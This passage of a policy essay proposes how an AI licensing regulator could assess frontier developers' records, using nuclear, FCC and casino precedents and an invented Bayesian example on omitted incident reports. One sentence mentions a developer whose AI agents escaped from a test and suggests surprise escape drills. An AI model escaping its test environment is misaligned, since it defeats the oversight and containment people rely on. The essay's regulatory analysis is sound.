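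The remaining objection concerns free speech. In the 1990s the US government required a license to export encryption software and treated posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his program, sued. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled for him, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what people could publish and too few protections against delay. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

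The case therefore set no precedent, and no one knows whether courts would treat model weights as speech. But a developer that wanted to publish its weights could make the same complaint about an AI license. That complaint would be strong if officials could refuse the license for "bad character" without defining the term, and much weaker if they first had to prove, within a fixed time, that the company had lied to them about safety.

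## How a regulator could judge a frontier AI developer's record

A regulator would have to define "bad character" before it could refuse an AI license on that ground. Nuclear, broadcasting and casino regulators have each worked out a definition in practice.

| | Nuclear: Three Mile Island Unit 1 | Broadcasting: RKO and the later policy | Casinos: Crown Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counted | In the end, only the people then in charge of the reactor | The licensee, its managers and owners; a parent company's misconduct made other faults worse | The company, its directors, managers and owners, and its systems and habits |
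| Proof needed | Findings from hearings and official investigations | For lies to the FCC, its own findings; for most other misconduct, a ruling by a court or another agency | Findings by an official inquiry, with no conviction needed |
| How old it could be | No fixed limit, but six-year-old misconduct counted for little after the staff had changed | Generally ten years for breaking FCC rules; no fixed limit for felonies | No fixed limit; the inquiry went back more than ten years |
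| What cured it | New managers, staff and procedures | Time, good conduct and steps to prevent a repeat; RKO sold its stations instead | A new owner, board and controls, tested under supervision |
| What the regulator did | Kept the reactor shut for six years, then allowed it to restart with conditions | Refused one license and let RKO sell the other stations | Let the casino stay open under a special manager |

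All three regulators held companies responsible for what their employees did and gave them credit for fixing problems. The nuclear commissioners gave the most credit for bringing in new managers, and Finkelstein, who led the inquiry into Crown Melbourne, gave the least.

An AI regulator couldn't simply copy any of them. If it waited for other bodies' rulings, as the FCC usually does, it would have little to work with. If it accepted new managers as a cure, it would be forgiving companies constantly, because people change jobs so often in the AI industry. Finkelstein's method suits AI companies best, but it took a royal commission to apply it to one casino. A regulator with several developers to judge needs something more routine, and it could work through seven questions in order:

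1. Does the conduct bear on safety, or on the company's honesty?
2. How good is the proof?
3. How serious was it, and did anyone mean to deceive?
4. What did senior managers know and do?
5. Is it recent, and is it part of a pattern?
6. What has the company done to repair it?
7. What is the mildest remedy that deals with the remaining risk?

### What goes into the record

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Metropolitan Edison Company* (1985), the order that let Three Mile Island restart, the commissioners considered only conduct with a rational connection to safe operation. A regulator applying this test to an AI developer would consider its safety tests, incident reports, model security, safety commitments and treatment of employees who raise concerns. The regulator would leave out the developer's lobbying, its executives' political opinions and its disputes over government contracts.

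Dishonesty that has nothing to do with safety is harder to classify. A developer that lied to investors about its revenue has not endangered the public, but a regulator has less reason to believe its test results. The FCC's compromise of waiting for a ruling before counting such dishonesty would work for AI developers too. The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence also listed four signs of an unsuitable operator that an AI regulator could adapt: misleading a licensing authority, refusing to cooperate with an investigation, committing crimes in the course of the licensed work, and breaking the rules that govern that work.

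Officials could then sort the evidence into three grades. The best is what a company has admitted, what its own documents prove, or what a court or agency has found after a hearing. Next come the findings of an independent investigator who had access to the company's records, such as METR's findings on Anthropic. Accusations come last, whoever makes them. An appendix to the Crown inquiry's report, the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *Suitability and public interest*, quotes a barrister, Susan Crennan, who advised the casino regulator to investigate rumors and give them no significant weight if they had no factual basis.

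An accusation would therefore be a good reason to inspect a developer but not to refuse it a license. For this approach to work, the regulator must be able to investigate accusations itself. Bergin, who led the inquiry into Crown's Sydney casino, wanted New South Wales to have a specialist casino regulator with the powers of a standing royal commission, according to the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *Bergin Inquiry recommendations*. An AI regulator would need similar powers to take sworn testimony and read internal messages.

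Developers should collect some of the evidence about their own record. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), broadcasters had to report relevant findings of misconduct once a year and make "diligent, good faith efforts" to learn of them, so a station could not excuse a failure to report by saying that nobody had told it about a ruling. AI developers could file a similar list each year that also includes findings by outside auditors and evaluators.

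### Seriousness, intent and senior managers

Officials should rate the possible harm and the intent separately, because failures of competence and failures of character need different remedies. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters could have had grave consequences, but there is no sign that anyone left it there on purpose, so it raises a question of competence. Backdating a minor report would harm nobody, but it would reveal a good deal about the character of the person who did it.

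Many cases fall between a mistake and a lie. Mikva cited an FCC decision that treated "wanton, gross, and callous" disregard for the truth as equivalent to an intent to deceive. The same standard would be useful for judging a developer whose executives certify a safety report none of them has checked.

Companies often answer that they followed legal advice. Mikva accepted that relying on a lawyer can sometimes make losing a license too harsh a penalty, but he did not accept that it excuses a clear breach of duty. At the Crown inquiry, Richard Murphy, an outside lawyer for the casino, testified that he did not see it as his role to tell the company what it should or shouldn't do. A letter from such a lawyer is evidence that the company had a legal argument it could make, but not that its executives thought they were being honest.

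A regulator would also need to ask how far up the company the problem went. Some of Crown's directors said that executives had kept the misconduct from them. The Royal Commission thought there might be some truth in this, but said it revealed an "ineffectual and incompetent board". A director who didn't know about misconduct can be cleared of dishonesty, but that ignorance can still be evidence that the company is not competent. To make ignorance harder to claim, a regulator could require a named executive to sign each safety report and state which staff members disagreed with it.

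### Pattern, age and repair

American regulators have received conflicting advice about whether to judge violations together or separately. The nuclear commissioners said that officials should generally not judge acts in isolation. The court in the RKO case quoted an earlier ruling that told the FCC to explain the part each violation played and not to rely on a "gestalt", meaning an overall impression. An AI regulator could follow both by writing a finding on each incident first and only then asking what connects them. Otherwise, five weak accusations can look like strong evidence when they are grouped together. The regulator should also avoid counting the same event twice, so a wrong figure that a developer repeats in four documents should count as one error.

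Two FCC cases show how a regulator can weigh the age of an offense against evidence of a pattern. In one, Administrative Law Judge Halprin declined to find that a felony conviction made a station owner unfit. The owner had acted willfully, but the conviction was for a single offense long ago, according to Mondaq's *ALJ Declines to Rubber Stamp EB Position on License Revocation*. In the other, *David Titus* (2014), an amateur radio operator had a felony conviction for a sexual offense involving a child. The judge ignored two juvenile offenses because they were more than ten years old. The commissioners overruled the judge and revoked the license. They held that the ten-year limit applies only to breaches of the FCC's own rules, and that the older offenses showed the adult conviction was not isolated.

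A ten-year limit on how far back a regulator looks would exclude almost nothing in AI, since Anthropic is younger than that and OpenAI is barely older. A regulator could use a shorter period for minor lapses, perhaps three years, and look further back only if a similar lapse occurred again. Deliberate deception should stay on the record until the company proves it has reformed.

Under the Titus decision, the FCC's staff had to prove the misconduct, but Titus then had to show that he had changed, because a licensee has much better evidence of its own reform than its regulator does. To judge reform, the FCC considers whether the licensee has done anything else seriously wrong, how much time has passed since the misconduct, what its reputation is, and what it has done to prevent a repeat. Reputation would be of little use in judging an AI company, because most of the people who know how it behaves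 work there or own shares in it.

The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence set a more demanding standard for companies. To become in substance a different corporation, a casino operator would have to understand what went wrong, replace the people responsible, end their influence, and have sound systems, a proper culture and new owners. Requiring new owners would be excessive for most failures at an AI developer, but the other conditions would apply.

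Repairs are most convincing when someone tests them against the original failure. After operators at Three Mile Island cheated on their exams, the Licensing Board ordered a two-year probation for the training program, with audits by outsiders who had played no part in the restart case. Two training managers had to make surprise visits to classes and tests personally, and the company had to check samples of exam answers for signs of cheating. A regulator could do much the same with a developer whose AI agents had escaped from a test. Inspectors could stage an escape without warning and see how long the company took to notice.

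### Remedies, from the mildest to the most severe

| Remedy | For an AI developer | When it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inspection | Unannounced checks of logs and more frequent reports | A careless omission that the company has repaired |
| Outside testing | The regulator repeats the main safety tests | Doubt about the developer's own results |
| Conditions on management | Certain people barred from safety roles; independent directors with their own staff | Misconduct by a few people, or weak supervision |
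| Limits on use | Release to a small group, with a check before each expansion | Repairs that nobody has yet tested in practice |
| Outside manager | Someone who can read every record and overrule the board | Misconduct throughout a company that many others depend on |
| Suspension | No new training or releases until the company fixes a stated problem | Serious danger, or refusal to hand over evidence |
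| Refusal or revocation | No license, and an orderly transfer or shutdown of existing services | Repeated deliberate deception, or the failure of milder remedies |

The list omits fines because they punish past conduct without making the next report more reliable, but a regulator could impose one alongside any of these remedies.

A regulator's remedy should depend on what the company did wrong. Adding inspectors helps more with a company that makes mistakes than with one that hides things. Norman and Marjorie Aamodt, who opposed the Three Mile Island restart, argued that round-the-clock federal inspection was no substitute for competent and trustworthy managers, and that the inspectors did not know the plant well enough. Their point applies even more to AI companies, where an inspector could sit in the office all day without learning that a test was running. For a developer that hides things,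 outside testing and direct access to its logs would be more useful than more visits.

Unit 1's return to service is a good model for limits on use. The operator had to submit a schedule for raising power in stages, with pauses to check that everything worked. The commissioners also ordered thorough inspections after six and twelve months. The same method would work for an AI developer whose honesty is in doubt. The developer could release a model to 1,000 users, then 100,000, then everyone, with the regulator reviewing incidents at each stage.

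A suspension needs a stated reason, so that everyone knows when it should end. The nuclear commissioners said the law required them to lift an emergency shutdown once the company had resolved the concerns behind it. Neither the neighbors' dislike of the reactor nor one minor issue still before a board allowed them to keep it closed. Because the restrictions on Fable 5 were unexplained, nobody outside the government could have judged whether the concerns behind them had been resolved.

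Refusal should be rare, but the regulator must be willing to refuse. In the British case about the three gaming clubs, the court thought some wrongdoing could be so flagrant and well publicized that no restructuring would restore public confidence. Refusal is easier before other people depend on the license. The BBC's *Crown Resorts* reported that Crown had spent A$2.2 billion on its Sydney complex, and New South Wales still kept the casino closed. An AI regulator would find it easier to refuse permission for a training run than to shut down a model that hospitals already use.

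The regulator has to follow its own published standards. Garland discussed a 1983 case in which the Interstate Commerce Commission revoked a license because its holder had convictions for murder and drug conspiracy. A court reversed the decision because the agency had disregarded its own standards for judging fitness. If a regulator has only required extra inspections of one developer, it needs a good explanation for suspending another that did the same thing.

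### A worked example with invented figures

Officials who read that a developer hid an incident may overreact or explain it away. A simple calculation can help them judge how much the incident should change their view of the developer. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a regulator is 90 per cent confident that a developer reports its incidents reliably. A reliable developer still omits 5 per cent of reportable incidents, through oversight, while an unreliable one omits 40 per cent. Inspectors then pick one such incident from the logs and find that the developer never reported it.

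If the regulator's 90 per cent confidence is justified, 3,600 of 4,000 hypothetical developers like this one would be reliable and 400 would not. Of the reliable developers, 5 per cent, or 180, would have omitted the incident, as would 40 per cent, or 160, of the unreliable ones. This developer is therefore one of 340 that omitted it, of which 180 are reliable. The regulator's confidence should fall to 180 ÷ 340, or about 53 per cent.

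If inspectors check a second, unrelated incident and find that the developer omitted that one too, confidence that the developer is reliable falls further. Only 5 per cent of the 180 reliable developers, or 9, would have done this again, compared with 64 of the 160 unreliable ones. Confidence is now 9 ÷ 73, or about 12 per cent.

An openly revised safety commitment should matter much less, because good developers also change their plans. Suppose that 30 per cent of reliable developers and 45 per cent of unreliable ones revise a commitment in a given period. Then 1,080 of the 3,600 reliable developers and 180 of the 400 unreliable ones do so, and confidence that a developer who revised a commitment is reliable falls only to 1,080 ÷ 1,260, or about 86 per cent. Four such revisions would lower it to 64 per cent if they were independent of each other. A commitment that a developer abandoned without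 telling anyone should count more like an omitted incident.

**The developer's own test results.** The regulator can now decide how much to trust a developer's report that a model passed a safety test. Suppose the regulator thinks a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the developer reports that it passed. A safe model always passes. If the model is dangerous, a reliable developer still reports a pass 10 per cent of the time, because its test misses the problem. An unreliable developer reports a pass 60 per cent of the time, because it also tests carelessly or leaves out bad results.

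At 90 per cent confidence, the chance that a dangerous model gets a clean report is (0.9 × 10%) + (0.1 × 60%), or 15 per cent. Of every 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 30 of those get a clean report, as do all 800 safe ones. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is therefore 30 ÷ 830, or about 4 per cent. By the same calculation, it is about 8 per cent after the regulator discovers one omission and about 12 per cent after two.

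Even after two omissions, the clean report lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 12. But if the regulator's limit were 5 per cent, the developer could have passed on its own evidence before the omissions and would need an outside test after them. If the regulator ignored the developer's report and ran an equally good test itself, a pass would leave a risk of only about 2 per cent. By these figures, a test that the regulator runs is stronger evidence than a report from a developer it trusts, and the developer's record matters most when the regulator can't run a test.

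**How much the assumptions matter.** The results depend heavily on the starting figures.

| Assumption | Confidence after one omission | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 53% | 12% |
| Regulator starts at 99% confidence | 93% | 61% |
| Regulator starts at 70% confidence | 23% | 4% |
| Reliable developers omit 10%, not 5% | 69% | 36% |
| Reliable developers omit 1%, not 5% | 18% | under 1% |

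The starting confidence is partly a matter of opinion, so two honest officials could disagree about whether the same omission makes a company untrustworthy. The omission rates are less subjective, because a regulator could estimate them from inspections of several developers. It could also reduce the reliable developers' rate by writing clear rules on what to report. Clear rules leave fewer innocent explanations for an omission, which makes an omission stronger evidence that a developer is unreliable.

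The calculation also assumes that the omissions are independent. If the same broken form caused both, the second adds little evidence, and confidence should stay closer to 53 per cent.

A more common mistake would be to count the omissions and ignore the incidents the developer did report. Suppose inspectors check ten incidents and find that the developer reported nine. An unreliable developer would very rarely do that well, so the regulator's confidence that the developer is reliable should rise from 90 per cent to about 99. With two omissions out of ten, confidence should fall only to about 85 per cent. The drop to 12 per cent applies only if inspectors checked two incidents and the developer had reported neither. A journalist who uncovers one hidden incident usually can't tell how many others the company reported properly, so a regulator should draw its own sample before it reacts.

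Dividing developers into reliable and unreliable is also crude, because a company may be reliable only about small incidents. Inspectors should therefore check the most serious incidents separately.

### Do past violations predict later ones?

Using a record in this way makes sense only if companies that have behaved badly are more likely to do so again. Mikva doubted this in the RKO case but had no statistics. Researchers have studied the question in other industries and found mixed results.

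The sociologist Edwin Sutherland, in *White Collar Crime* (1949), counted the rulings by courts and agencies against 70 of the largest American corporations over their whole histories. He found 980, an average of 14 each, and 68 of the 70 had at least two. This shows that large companies often break the law more than once. Having more than one ruling doesn't help a regulator choose between these companies, because almost all of them did, after an average of about 45 years in business.

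Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager found bigger differences in *Corporate Crime* (1980), a study of federal enforcement against 582 large corporations in 1975 and 1976. Among manufacturers with at least one violation, about 13 per cent accounted for roughly half of the violations. But the study covers only two years, so it doesn't show whether the worst companies stayed the worst. Big companies also have more factories to inspect, and inspectors tend to return to places where they found something before.

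The study closest to a real test of prediction comes from trucking. In 2014 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates American trucking companies, published a check of its scoring system. It used two years of old records to identify the companies the system would have flagged, then counted crashes over the next 18 months. The flagged companies had about 79 per cent more crashes per vehicle than the others. The scores included earlier crashes as well as violations, so violations alone might predict less. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned the same year that most trucking companies had too little data for reliable comparisons, and that many of those labeled high-risk did not go on to crash.

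The trucking result is a fair reason to inspect companies with bad records more often. It is a much weaker reason to refuse one a license, since a prediction that holds for a large group can be wrong about a single member. The shortage of data would also be far worse in AI, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of trucking companies but only a handful of frontier developers, and severe AI incidents are rare. Nobody could build a reliable statistical score from so few cases, so an AI regulator would have to reason about what each incident revealed and check its conclusions against later inspections.

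### Three objections

**A careless company can build a safe model.** A regulator should therefore not declare a model dangerous because its developer lied about something else. The developer's record affects how far officials should rely on its evidence, so a company with a bad record should be able to make up for it with evidence from someone else. In the worked example, a model from a developer that had omitted two incidents still carried a 12 per cent risk after passing the developer's own test. Passing an independent test as good as a reliable developer's would reduce that to about 1 per cent, provided the two tests didn't tend to miss the same problems.

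But a license to develop AI covers more than one model. The developer will update its current model, discover faults in it and decide whether to tell anyone, and it will soon train another. A good test result is evidence about the version tested, but it is weak evidence of how the developer will handle any of this. A regulator could reasonably approve the careless company's current model and still refuse to let it train a more powerful one without supervision.

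**Newcomers have no record.** If a regulator demanded a long history of good conduct, only existing companies could qualify. Casino regulators look instead at the people behind a new company, as Bergin did with Crown's Sydney subsidiary. Many founders of new AI companies have worked at older ones, and a regulator could ask what they did there when something went wrong. This would also stop executives from escaping a bad record by starting again under a new name.

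A founder from a university may have no relevant history. The regulator could give the founder's company a provisional license for smaller models and inspect it frequently to build up a record. Suppose the regulator starts with 70 per cent confidence in the company, then checks five incidents and finds that the company reported them all. By the figures in the worked example, its confidence would rise to about 96 per cent, higher than its confidence in an older developer that nobody had checked. The government should probably pay for the inspections, since otherwise the cost would weigh most heavily on the smallest companies.

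**Staff and leaders change quickly.** A record from two years ago may describe people who have since left. This makes both good and bad records less reliable as evidence, though companies rarely mention that it applies to good ones. A developer that earned its reputation under a careful safety team should not keep the benefit of that reputation after the team has left.

The regulator could require prompt notice when a developer replaces its chief executive, its head of safety or a large part of its safety staff, much as airlines must report changes of management. Officials would then check whether the old procedures still worked. If the company said that the people behind past misconduct had left, officials would also apply Bergin's test, which was whether those people could still "dominate, manage or meaningfully influence" the business. A founder who resigns as chief executive but keeps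 enough shares to choose the next one would fail that test.
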